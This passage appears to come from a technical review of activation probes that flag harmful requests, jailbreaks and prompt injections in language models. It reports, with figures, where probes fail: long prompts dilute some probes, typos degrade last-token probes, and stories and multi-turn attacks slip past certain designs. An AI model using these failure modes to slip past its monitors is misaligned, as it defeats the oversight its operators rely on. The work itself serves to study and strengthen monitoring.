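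Validation data from unfamiliar sources would make the choice of layer more meaningful. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests probes for malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. It compares layers on data whose tasks, attacks and agent instructions all differ from the training data, and reports the best layer for each model. The reported scores are somewhat optimistic because the same data was used to select the layer and to test it. The paper advises developers to choose a layer on a small, separate set of labelled attacks and then fix it before testing. If several layers are still nearly tied, the probes from all of them belong in the equally accurate set.

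### Two poolings at the same layer

Llorente-Saguer also tested probes that read the same layer in different ways. The training data were 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The evaluation added harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, along with harmless questions that contain alarming words.

One version of the probe used maximum pooling, which takes the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens. If three tokens have the activations (1, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 1), the result is (2, 4), which none of the tokens has. The other version read only the last token of the chat template, where the model is about to begin its answer. That token is the same for every prompt, so its activation varies only with the text before it.

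On the four instruction-tuned models, the two probes' weight vectors were 73 degrees apart on average. The probes differed in both pooling and fitting method, but the two fitting methods produced directions only about 9 degrees apart when the pooling was the same, so most of the angle must come from the pooling.

Both probes performed very well on activations pooled by their own method, with average AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.991. Llorente-Saguer then applied each direction to activations pooled by the other method. AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.996, so each direction still ranked most harmful prompts above most harmless ones, although AUROC fell considerably for some of the last-token directions.

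In another test, Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and retrained the probes. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for the last-token probes but changed by at most 0.02 for the maximum-pooled probes. The two kinds of probe therefore depend on largely separate signals, and a novel attack could plausibly disrupt one without affecting the other. The study does not test this, since its prompts are short, direct requests in English with no attempt to evade detection.

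At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 69% of harmful prompts on average when it read the end of the plain prompt and 91% when it read the end of the chat template. AUROC rose only from 0.972 to 0.993. The selected layer also changed in every model, so the gain is not purely an effect of token position.

### Why an angle is not a disagreement rate

A 73-degree angle need not mean that two probes often disagree, because their weights may differ mainly in directions that real prompts hardly use. To see how much this matters, suppose two linear probes with weights $w$ and $v$ read the same activations, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the entries of an activation vary and how they vary together. The correlation between the two probes' scores is

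$$\rho=\frac{w^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(w^\top\Sigma w)(v^\top\Sigma v)}}$$

The correlation $\rho$ between two probes' scores equals the cosine of the angle between their weights if every activation entry varies equally and independently, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If the scores follow a normal distribution and each probe flags half of the inputs, the disagreement rate is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. An angle of 73 degrees would then mean 41% disagreement if the entries varied equally and independently, but without that condition the same angle is compatible with almost any disagreement rate.

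Two invented examples with two-number activations show how misleading the angle can be:

| Weights of the two probes | Angle | Standard deviations of the two numbers | Correlation of scores | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 90° | 10 and 1 | 0.98 | 6% |
| (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | 11° | 1 and 10 | 0 | 50% |

The probes in the top row have perpendicular weights but mostly agree, because they treat the number that varies most in the same way. In the bottom row, the probes' weights look almost identical, but they differ slightly on the number that varies most, so the probes classify half of the inputs differently.

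The angle between two probes' weight vectors is even less informative when the probes use different pooling, because each probe then multiplies its weights by a different vector. Whether the probes agree depends on how the maximum-pooled and last-token activations vary together across prompts, which cannot be determined from the weights. The same is true of probes at different layers.

Llorente-Saguer's comparison of the two fitting methods shows that a small angle can hide real disagreement. One method subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. The other starts from that direction and adjusts it to increase AUROC. With the same layer and pooling, their results across the 12 models were:

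| Fitting method | Average AUROC | Average recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Adjusted to increase AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |

The probes' AUROCs differ by 0.007, but their recalls differ by 9 percentage points, so they disagree on at least 9% of the harmful prompts on average and could disagree on as many as 50%. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, the recalls were 65.4% and 83.4%, so the probes disagree on at least 18% of the harmful prompts.

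These recalls are uncertain. With 750 harmless prompts, a 1% false-positive rate allows only seven or eight false alarms, so a few unusual prompts can move the threshold. The 95% interval for the 65.4% figure runs from 54.5% to 73.7%.

A probe can also fail when the developer updates the language model. Llorente-Saguer trained probes on each family's base model and applied them to its other versions at the same layer. For Gemma-3, the probe direction trained on the base model was 73 degrees from the one trained on the instruction-tuned model. AUROC fell only from 0.979 to 0.922, but recall fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. The old and new probes must therefore disagree on at least 57.6% of the harmful prompts. Resetting the threshold would not have helped, because the study had already set it for 1% false positives on the new model.

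For Llama-3.2, the base direction was 52 degrees from the direction trained on the version without refusals, yet it had 3 points higher recall on that version. So a large angle can occur with a serious failure or with no failure. In the Gemma result, more than four fifths of the harmful prompts were missed despite an AUROC of 0.922, so the cross-pooling AUROCs near 0.91 should not be too reassuring.

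### Layers and attention heads on unfamiliar prompts

An early comparison suggested that middle layers transfer best. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and data theft, using only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts per probe. They combined the probes by taking the highest of the 55 scores, then tested the combination on 100 HarmBench requests and 100 school mathematics problems.

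On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on familiar data was high at nearly every layer. With attention outputs, accuracy on HarmBench was high in the middle layers but dropped at both ends of the model, where the probes passed too many harmful requests. Attention outputs also did slightly better than the residual stream on new data:

| What the probe read | Average accuracy on familiar data | Average accuracy on new data |
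|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 90% | 65% |
| Residual stream | 89% | 60% |

The gap between the two versions grew from one point on familiar data to five points on new data, but both failed often. Accuracy on HarmBench was much lower for Qwen2-7B, so the advantage of the middle layers may not generalize. The mathematics problems were an easy test for false alarms because they look nothing like misuse.

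Wang and colleagues compared probes on the first, middle and last layers. All three scored highly on familiar data and declined by a similar amount on new data, probably because the probes had learned phrasing and vocabulary, which are available throughout the model.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, June 2026) examined layer depth and generalisation more directly. In November, Mitra reported errors in the evaluation code and said the paper's empirical results were not supported, so the analysis gives no reason to prefer deeper layers.

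A probe can also read individual attention heads instead of a whole layer. Each layer has several heads, which gather information from the text in parallel, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 across all its layers. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* inserts three learned vectors near the start of the prompt and records how much attention each head directs to them from the final token. A classifier then uses these measurements to detect harmful intent.

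The researchers drew 40 random subsets of 20 heads and recorded each subset's worst AUROC across nine unfamiliar domains. These worst scores averaged 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a 95% range from 0.25 to 0.83. At the low end, the detector usually ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones. Some subsets may have been weaker on familiar data, so the range does not measure disagreement among equally accurate detectors. It still shows how much performance can depend on which heads the detector reads, which many developers would treat as a technical detail.

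Selecting the heads deliberately did not help much. A subset spread across the layers reached only the 65th percentile of the random draws, and a subset of the heads ranked highest for safety reached only the 47th. A separate analysis of individual heads suggests avoiding those in the first 11 layers, which had an average AUROC of 0.51 for harmful intent, compared with 0.71 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones. The paper used all the heads for its main tests on unfamiliar data, which avoids choosing a subset.

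## Varying the type of classifier

A developer still has to choose a type of classifier after fixing the training prompts, layer and tokens. The simplest type uses the difference between the average activations on misuse and benign prompts, while the most complex types learn which tokens to combine and what information to keep from earlier in a conversation. Most types classify familiar prompts nearly perfectly, but their decision boundaries divide unfamiliar prompts differently.

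### How each type draws its boundary

A mean-difference probe subtracts the average harmless activation, $\mu_-$, from the average harmful one, $\mu_+$, and uses the difference as its weights. Its boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the line between the two averages.

This method ignores how much each number varies within a class. A whitened mean-difference probe corrects for that with the weights

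$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. The correction reduces the weight on numbers that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to harm. Logistic regression also gives a flat boundary, but the training prompts closest to the boundary influence it most, since prompts far on the correct side add almost nothing to the loss.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, which average (4, 4) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for harmless ones. Within each class they vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. Up to a constant factor, the mean-difference weights are (1, 1) and the whitened weights are (4, 1). If each threshold is halfway between the class averages and the numbers follow normal distributions, both probes classify more than 99.9% of familiar prompts correctly. But they disagree about these two new attacks:

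| Activation of the new attack | Mean-difference score (threshold 4) | Whitened score (threshold 10) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 5, flag | 8, pass |
| (3, 0) | 3, pass | 12, flag |

The directions can be much further apart in real activations. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, then trained probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. The average cosine similarity was 0.02 (about 89°) between the mean-difference and whitened directions, 0.07 (about 86°) between the mean-difference and logistic directions, and 0.30 (about 73°) between the whitened and logistic directions.

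The paper describes the probes as equally accurate, but their best accuracies were 81% for mean difference, 97% for the whitened version and 92% for logistic regression, each at a different layer. A classifier that used only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions reached 80%, so the mean-difference probe was barely more accurate than that baseline. The experiment shows that the fitting method can drastically change a probe's direction, but it doesn't show that equally accurate misuse probes disagree.

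A kernel probe can draw a curved boundary. With a radial-basis kernel, the most common choice, its score is

$$s(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}+b$$

Here $x_i$ is a stored training activation, $y_i$ is 1 if its prompt was harmful and −1 if it was harmless, and $\alpha_i$ is its learned influence. Harmful training prompts raise the scores of nearby activations and harmless ones lower them, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly this effect fades with distance. Far from every training prompt, the score is close to the constant $b$. In the two-number example, either linear probe would give an attack at (10, 10) a very high score, but a kernel probe would give it a score close to $b$, which is probably too low to flag it.

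Each unit in a multilayer probe outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The effect of one activation on the score can therefore depend on other activations, so a mention of malware could raise the score a lot in a request to deploy it but hardly at all in a request to remove it. In a linear probe, the same change in an activation always has the same effect on the score. The multilayer probe's boundary consists of flat pieces joined at angles, and the outermost pieces extend indefinitely into regions with no training data.

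### From token scores to one verdict

A probe that scores every token also needs a pooling rule, which an attention probe learns from the training data. With a weighting vector $q$ and a scoring vector $v$, its output is

$$s=\sum_j a_j\,(v\cdot x_j),\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{q\cdot x_k}}$$

The weights $a_j$ add up to 1, so even a token that stands out can get little weight in a long prompt. Suppose $q\cdot x_j$ is 6 for one token and 0 for all the others. That token gets 80% of the weight when there are 100 others, but only 0.04% when there are 900,000.

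A recurrent probe reads the tokens in order and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each one. In a simple version, the new state is

$$h_t=(1-z_t)\,h_{t-1}+z_t\,c_t$$

where $c_t$ comes from the current token and $z_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state to replace. The probe computes $z_t$ from the token as well, so it can learn to keep information from a suspicious message through many harmless ones.

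The other pooling rules have no learned weights. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several, including the mean, the maximum, the last token's score and the highest average over any short window of tokens. A related rule keeps a moving average, in which each new value is half the current token's score and half the previous value, and takes its peak. The same token scores can give very different results under these rules, as three invented ten-token prompts show:

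| Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Highest three-token average | Peak of moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 6, the rest at 0 | 0.6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Three neighbouring tokens at 3, the rest at 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Every token at 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last prompt ranks highest under the mean, the first under the maximum, and the middle one under the three-token average. Two probes with identical weights can therefore disagree only because they pool differently.

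Rules that use the peak score avoid dilution but produce more false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 500-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.05% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, so the increase would be smaller, but it can still be large. One Gemini probe that sums the maximum scores from 20 learned scoring vectors flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones.

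The clearest evidence on pooling comes from the two linear probes by Kramár and colleagues, which differ only in their pooling, seed and threshold:

| Test prompts | Mean over tokens | Peak of moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 5.4% |
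| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% |

The probes perform similarly on the two sets of short, direct prompts, but they must disagree on at least 97% of the long attacks and 67% of the jailbreaks. Much of this disagreement looks like a threshold problem. A threshold that suits short prompts is too low for the peaks in longer ones, so the moving-average probe flags far more of almost every unfamiliar kind of prompt, whether harmful or not.

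The whole-prompt attention probe has the dilution problem, as it missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. The short-window attention probe, which takes attention-weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest, missed 9% of short attacks and 3% of long ones.

### Four classifiers on the same activations

A study has to keep the activations fixed to isolate the effect of the classifier. Dominik Schwarz did this in *The Entanglement Wall*, which tests whether probes can distinguish a harmful request from legitimate work on the same topic.

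For each of five language models, Schwarz trained a mean-difference, a logistic, a kernel and a multilayer probe on the same stored activations, pooled by taking the maximum of each entry across the prompt's tokens. The training data were 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Schwarz used another 100 from each source to choose the layer and threshold, setting each threshold at the fifth percentile of the harmful prompts' scores in this second set to aim for a recall of about 95%.

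Schwarz first checked the probes on 320 more AdvBench prompts and 250 harmless XSTest questions, many of which contain alarming words. The mean-difference probes flagged 94% to 98% of the harmful prompts, and the other probes flagged 92% to 97%. No probe flagged more than 1.2% of the harmless questions.

The main test used 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form. In one example of such a contrast, the harmless task is to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation and the harmful one is to adapt it for unauthorised use. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of harmful requests flagged and the second is the share of harmless requests flagged:

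| Language model | Mean difference | Logistic | Kernel | Multilayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100%, 99% | 53%, 7% | 20%, 1% | 29%, 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 99%, 99% | 63%, 6% | 24%, 1% | 51%, 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94%, 81% | 50%, 1% | 40%, 10% | 46%, 1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 100%, 97% | 67%, 7% | 39%, 3% | 53%, 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94%, 69% | 43%, 3% | 57%, 21% | 29%, 0% |

The mean-difference probes caught nearly every harmful request but also blocked most of the legitimate work. The other probes allowed most legitimate work but missed between a third and four fifths of the harmful requests.

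These counts put tight limits on how often some probes disagree. For Llama, the mean-difference and kernel probes both had an AUROC of 0.998 on the familiar check. They missed 9 and 11 of its 320 harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so they disagreed on at most 20 of 570 prompts, or 3.5%. On the pairs, the mean-difference probe flagged all 70 harmful requests and the kernel probe flagged 14, so they disagreed on exactly 56. They also disagreed on at least 68 of the 70 harmless requests, which brings the total to at least 124 of 140, or about 89%.

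The three alternatives to mean difference also disagree with one another. For Llama, the logistic and kernel probes must differ on at least 33% of the harmful requests. The kernel probe had the lowest recall on four of the five models, as we might expect if its scores fade with distance from the training prompts. On Qwen 2.5 32B, however, it had the highest recall of the three alternatives. The ranking of the three therefore gives a developer no consistent basis for choosing among them.

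The pairs are synthetic, in English and few in number, so results on them do not predict error rates on real traffic. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but found the two requests similar in form in only 72% of pairs. The mean-difference probes did show the same pattern on 380 further pairs in three separate collections, catching 84% to 100% of the harmful requests and blocking 47% to 100% of the harmless ones.

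### How much comes from the threshold

Most of the difference between the mean-difference probes and the others probably comes from their thresholds. Harmful and harmless training prompts score so far apart that many thresholds between them work almost equally well on familiar data. The matched requests tend to score within that gap. The mean-difference thresholds were below most of the matched requests' scores, so those probes flagged nearly all of the requests, while the other probes' thresholds were above most of the scores.

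Schwarz also tested thresholds suited to the new requests. The method chose a threshold on four fifths of the pairs, applied it to the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every pair had served as a test. We can compare the results using the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests blocked, which is 50% for a probe that flags everything. For Llama, this gives:

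| Classifier | AUROC on the pairs | Average error, original threshold | Average error, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.701 | 49% | 33% |
| Logistic | 0.799 | 27% | 30% |
| Kernel | 0.726 | 41% | 28% |
| Multilayer | 0.778 | 36% | 36% |

Llama's mean-difference and kernel probes had similar AUROCs but recalls of 100% and 20%. With new thresholds, their error rates were only five percentage points apart.

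The mean-difference and logistic probes also rank requests differently. Their AUROCs of 0.701 and 0.799 imply that they disagree on at least 9% of the comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request. Even with new thresholds, all the classifiers made many errors. Across the five models, the average error was 23% to 33% for mean difference and 16% to 38% for the alternatives.

This happened even though the probes usually scored a harmful request above its harmless partner, in 83% to 93% of pairs for the mean-difference probes and 94% to 97% for the logistic probes. But scores also vary by topic. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 7, while those about phishing score 5 and 3. Both pairs are in the right order, but a threshold of 6 blocks the harmless malware request and misses the harmful phishing request, and no other threshold separates all four correctly.

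Changing the training data helped much more than changing the threshold. For three of the models, Schwarz trained logistic, kernel and multilayer probes on matched pairs and tested them on other pairs. Their AUROCs were between 0.980 and 0.995, and the three types differed by at most 0.006 on any one model. The choice of classifier apparently mattered most when the training data did not determine how to treat the new requests. Some of the improvement may come from patterns in how the language model wrote the pairs, since classifiers that counted only words or short strings of characters also reached about 0.95.

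A supplementary experiment in the same study compares two especially well-matched classifiers. Schwarz trained both on the same averaged activations from 3,008 requests in 43 categories. One was a whitened mean-difference probe. The other was a local-covariance probe, which finds the 125 training examples from each class that are nearest to each new prompt and fits a boundary to them. On the data used to set the thresholds, both probes caught 565 of 595 harmful requests and wrongly flagged the same one of 479 harmless requests. The threshold rule guaranteed that the probes would have equal recall, but not that they would have equal false positives.

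On a collection of 217 matched pairs, the recalls for Llama were 85% and 56%. The two probes must therefore have disagreed on at least 29% of the harmful requests, compared with at most 10% of those used for calibration. Different thresholds could have produced the Llama gap, but not the one for the smaller Qwen model:

| Probe for Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmful requests flagged, out of 217 | Harmless requests flagged, out of 217 |
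|---|---|---|
| Whitened mean difference | 175 | 11 |
| Local covariance | 151 | 13 |

The whitened probe flagged more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. A difference in thresholds alone cannot produce this pattern, so the probes must rank the requests differently. Judging by the totals alone, the difference in rankings could be small, because two changed verdicts would be enough to produce the pattern.

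### The Gemini designs on different kinds of attack

Kramár and colleagues report a more striking reversal. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. An early one takes the highest token score for each of several learned scoring vectors and combines these maxima with learned weights. The table compares it with the short-window attention probe and gives the possible range of disagreement between the two:

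| Attacks | Missed by early AlphaEvolve probe | Missed by short-window attention probe | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 9.28% | 8.58% | 0.7% to 17.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 42.28% | 2.41% | 39.9% to 44.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories (automated red teaming) | 28.07% | 42.46% | 14.4% to 70.5% |
| Attacks over several turns | 33.20% | 26.25% | 7.0% to 59.5% |
| Long attacks | 7.79% | 3.03% | 4.8% to 10.8% |

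The AlphaEvolve probe missed about 18 times as many jailbreaks as the attention probe, but only two thirds as many of the attacks rewritten as stories. Each probe used one threshold for all the test sets, so a difference in thresholds alone could not explain why the ranking reversed. A developer who chose between these probes by testing them on jailbreaks would pick the one that misses more attacks rewritten as stories.

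The reversal also appeared at higher thresholds. An earlier version of the analysis gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, which raised the thresholds and may have led to different seeds. In that version, the AlphaEvolve probe missed more of the jailbreaks than the attention probe did (52% against 8%) but fewer of the stories (59% against 70%).

Another AlphaEvolve probe, from the end of the search, was much more sensitive to this change. Its miss rate rose from 10% to 24% on short attacks but from 11% to 47% on jailbreaks, so it had probably caught many jailbreaks by a narrow margin. Disagreement measured at one threshold can therefore be a poor guide to disagreement at another.

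It is less certain that the two probes in the table were equally accurate. Their recalls on short attacks differ by only 0.7 percentage points, but even those attacks come from a different distribution than the training data, and Kramár and colleagues do not report each probe's recall on held-out prompts from the training sources. The jailbreaks are also less varied than their number suggests. The researchers made all 17,108 by applying known transformations to the short attacks, so a probe that fails on one transformation can miss hundreds of prompts for the same reason.

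These differences barely show in overall scores. When the researchers simulated repeating their seed selection many times, the attention probe had a lower overall test loss than the final AlphaEvolve probe in 51% of the comparisons, practically a tie. Yet the reported versions must disagree on at least 9% of the jailbreaks and 15% of the stories. The attention probe did better on the jailbreaks but worse on the stories.

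### Three designs with much more training data

The Iris experiments by Alfano and colleagues give a more reassuring result. Their training data came from long conversations with AI agents, divided into more than a million labelled passages that each contained one request, action or explanation. The researchers then tested recurrent, multilayer and attention probes on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests from CyberSecEval, an outside benchmark:

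| Probe | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.962 | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Multilayer | 0.955 | 74.6% | 3.7% |
| Attention | 0.956 | 81.1% | 6.3% |

The largest gap in recall is 6.5 percentage points, far smaller than most of the gaps in the matched-pair and Gemini studies. Different thresholds could explain the whole pattern, since recall and false positives rise together.

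But the probes may have missed different attacks. The multilayer and attention probes could have disagreed on anywhere from 6.5% to 44.3% of the harmful requests, and the paper does not report how often they did.

The outside requests were also only partly novel. They were isolated prompts, unlike the long conversations used for training, but they concerned techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. Alfano and colleagues had used the same catalogue to plan their synthetic training data, so that data probably covered many of these techniques.

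Even on held-out conversations, the designs were close only when the researchers judged each conversation as a whole:

| Probe | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmful passages flagged | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 94.1% | 93.1% | 10.8% |
| Multilayer | 92.7% | 83.3% | 8.7% |
| Attention | 93.0% | 88.4% | 16.7% |

A probe can miss several harmful passages before it flags a conversation, so conversation-level results hide disagreement about when to intervene. The recurrent and multilayer probes must disagree on at least 9.8% of the harmful passages. The recurrent probe also flagged more harmful passages and fewer harmless ones than the attention probe. Each probe had separate thresholds for user requests and model replies, but thresholds cannot explain that difference because the recurrent probe had higher recall on both. The multilayer probe read a later layer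 than the other two, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the classifier.

The recurrent and multilayer probes located harmful passages about equally well after training on 10,000 labelled passages, but the recurrent probe improved more with larger datasets.

Adding new sources of data had a similar effect. Alfano and colleagues compared probes trained only on synthetic conversations with probes trained on a mixture that included data from real deployments and outside suppliers. They tested both on held-out conversations from those additional sources, measuring AUROC only at false-positive rates up to 10% and rescaling it so that chance performance scored 0.5. The broader data raised the recurrent probe's score from 0.698 to 0.836 and the attention probe's from 0.625 to 0.713, so the gap between them grew from 0.073 to 0.123.

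## Designing stress tests that separate the probes

The comparisons so far used whatever unfamiliar data the researchers had. To learn how much the choice of probe matters, a developer needs stress tests, which are evaluations designed to test a behaviour that ordinary held-out data does not cover. D'Amour and colleagues developed this method on image, medical and language models, not on activation probes.

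### Spreading apart or dropping together

An underspecified training procedure can produce many predictors with similar held-out performance, even when the training data and the type of model stay fixed. To find out whether those predictors behave differently, D'Amour and colleagues retrain the model several times, changing only an arbitrary part of the procedure, usually the random seed. They confirm that held-out accuracy hardly varies, then run every copy through stress tests. Any systematic difference between the copies must come from the arbitrary change.

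In one case study, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had already learned from a much bigger collection of images. The stress tests were degraded versions of the ordinary test photographs and ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets:

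| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

A stress test exposes underspecification only when it makes the copies' accuracies spread apart. Changing the brightness lowered the ResNet copies' accuracy by 15 points, but they all lost nearly the same amount, so a new seed would not have helped. Pixelation did separate the copies, with a standard deviation more than 20 times as large as on ordinary photographs.

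Activation probes can also all perform worse on the same dataset. Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes to detect high-stakes situations. Their AUROCs were between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar data, and each AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on another dataset, leaving them in a slightly narrower range of 0.686 to 0.774.

But models with similar scores can still disagree on many inputs. On ObjectNet, the accuracy of the ResNet copies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, yet pairs of copies gave different answers for 50.9% of the images on average, compared with 24.5% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of these disagreements are between two wrong answers, which can't happen when a probe only flags or passes a prompt.

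D'Amour and colleagues also check whether some copies of a model are systematically better than others. The same check on probes would randomly reassign the misses for each attack, so that if 20 of 50 probes miss it, 20 probes chosen at random are counted as missing it, and then recalculate each probe's recall. Repeating this many times shows how much recall would vary by luck alone. If 40% of the probes miss each of 100 attacks, the standard deviation from luck is about five points. On ObjectNet, the actual variation among the ResNet copies was larger than in almost all the shuffled results (p = 0.002), but on ordinary photographs it was not unusually large (p = 0.20).

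For their language case study, they trained the language model BERT from scratch five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each model 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 versions scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on ordinary test sentences. In the stress test, the wording was enough to find the right answer, but a version could also guess from stereotypes about who does which job. The correlation between a version's answers and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of system, so the seed mattered about as much as the type of system. Ordinary accuracy barely predicted this reliance on gender, with a rank correlation of only 0.08.

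### Separate results for each attack family

The simplest stress test is a stratified evaluation, which divides an existing test set into groups and reports the results for each. D'Amour and colleagues did this by skin type for a dermatology model. For a misuse probe, the natural groups are families of attack, such as direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in documents.

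Fomin's results show how much an average can conceal. The table compares logistic probes that read Llama-3.1-8B at different points. For each row except the last, Fomin trained the probe on all the other datasets, so the figures are recall on a collection the probe had never seen:

| Held-out collection | Layer 31, end of user message | Layer 31, end of chat template | Layer 27, end of user message |
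|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 42.8% | 65.0% | 44.8% |
| LLMail (instructions hidden in emails) | 71.4% | 29.1% | 84.0% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 79.4% | 82.2% | 73.4% |
| Multilingual jailbreaks | 55.8% | 53.4% | 61.4% |
| Average accuracy, all 17 collections | 81.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |

At layer 31, a probe that read the end of the chat template had recall 22 points higher on HarmBench and 42 points lower on LLMail than a probe that read the end of the user's message. The two probes must therefore disagree on at least 22% of HarmBench and 42% of LLMail, although their average accuracies differ by only three points. The probes at layers 27 and 31 have almost the same average accuracy but must disagree on at least 12.6% of the emails. Thresholds may explain some of this disagreement, because Fomin retrained the probe for each collection and used a fixed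 threshold of 0.5.

Families can still be too broad. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, but the layer-31 probe's recall differed by 48 points between them, so it makes sense to report recall for each collection as well as the family's average.

Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after the user's message and trained probes to read the activation at the end of that instruction. An instruction to read the message carefully lowered the average AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.004 across nine held-out datasets, but it helped on two of them and cut the AUROC on Mosscap from 0.83 to 0.63.

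### Sets that differ from the training data in a known way

In a shifted evaluation, the whole test set differs from the training data in a way the developer chooses. The Gemini tests by Kramár and colleagues are a good example to follow. To test long prompts, they combined short harmful requests with a lot of code, placing the request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. They built long harmless prompts similarly, so a probe could not infer the label from length alone. Their multi-turn attacks begin innocently and become harmful, while the matching harmless conversations discuss security but stay harmless. They made their known jailbreaks by transforming short attacks, so a developer can compare each jailbreak with the original request.

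Ideally, each test set changes only one thing, which is easy to get wrong with new languages. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models refuse harmful requests in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, has 14 direct requests in English. The versions in the other languages have the same intent but add a culturally familiar setting, such as a request for historical research. If a probe caught the English requests and missed the Yoruba ones, either the language or the setting could be responsible. To separate the two, a developer would need requests with and without the added setting in both languages. The tests also need harmless prompts in each language, because a probe that flagged everything in Yoruba would catch every harmful Yoruba request.

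### Pairs that keep or reverse the label

A contrastive evaluation changes one property of a prompt and compares the probe's verdicts on the two versions. The verdict should stay the same if the edit keeps the label, as a spelling mistake does, and change if the edit reverses it. A label-reversing pair should count as a pass only if the probe gets both prompts right, because a probe that flags everything would still get every harmful prompt right.

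When comparing probes, it matters which pairs each one fails. In another case study, D'Amour and colleagues altered the time of day in hospital records and compared two networks that predict kidney injury and differ only in their random seed. Some of each network's decisions changed, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, used label-preserving edits on activation probes. They trained five designs on the same Llama-3.1-8B activations from 29 public datasets. One test added a few ordinary slips, such as typos and wrong punctuation, mostly near the end of the message. The other put typos in about half the words. A language model acting as judge compared the responses of three language models to original and edited prompts, and found that the models had understood the request in the same way in 94.6% of cases. The table shows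 how much recall each probe lost at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Probe design | Slips near the end | Typos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Multilayer, average of all tokens | 0.3 points | 16.8 points |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Maximum for each scoring vector, all tokens | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |

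The multilayer probe lost the least recall in one test and the most in the other. A typo greatly changes the activation at its own position, but the effect fades within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore vulnerable to typos near the end, while one that takes a plain average over all tokens is vulnerable to typos throughout the text.

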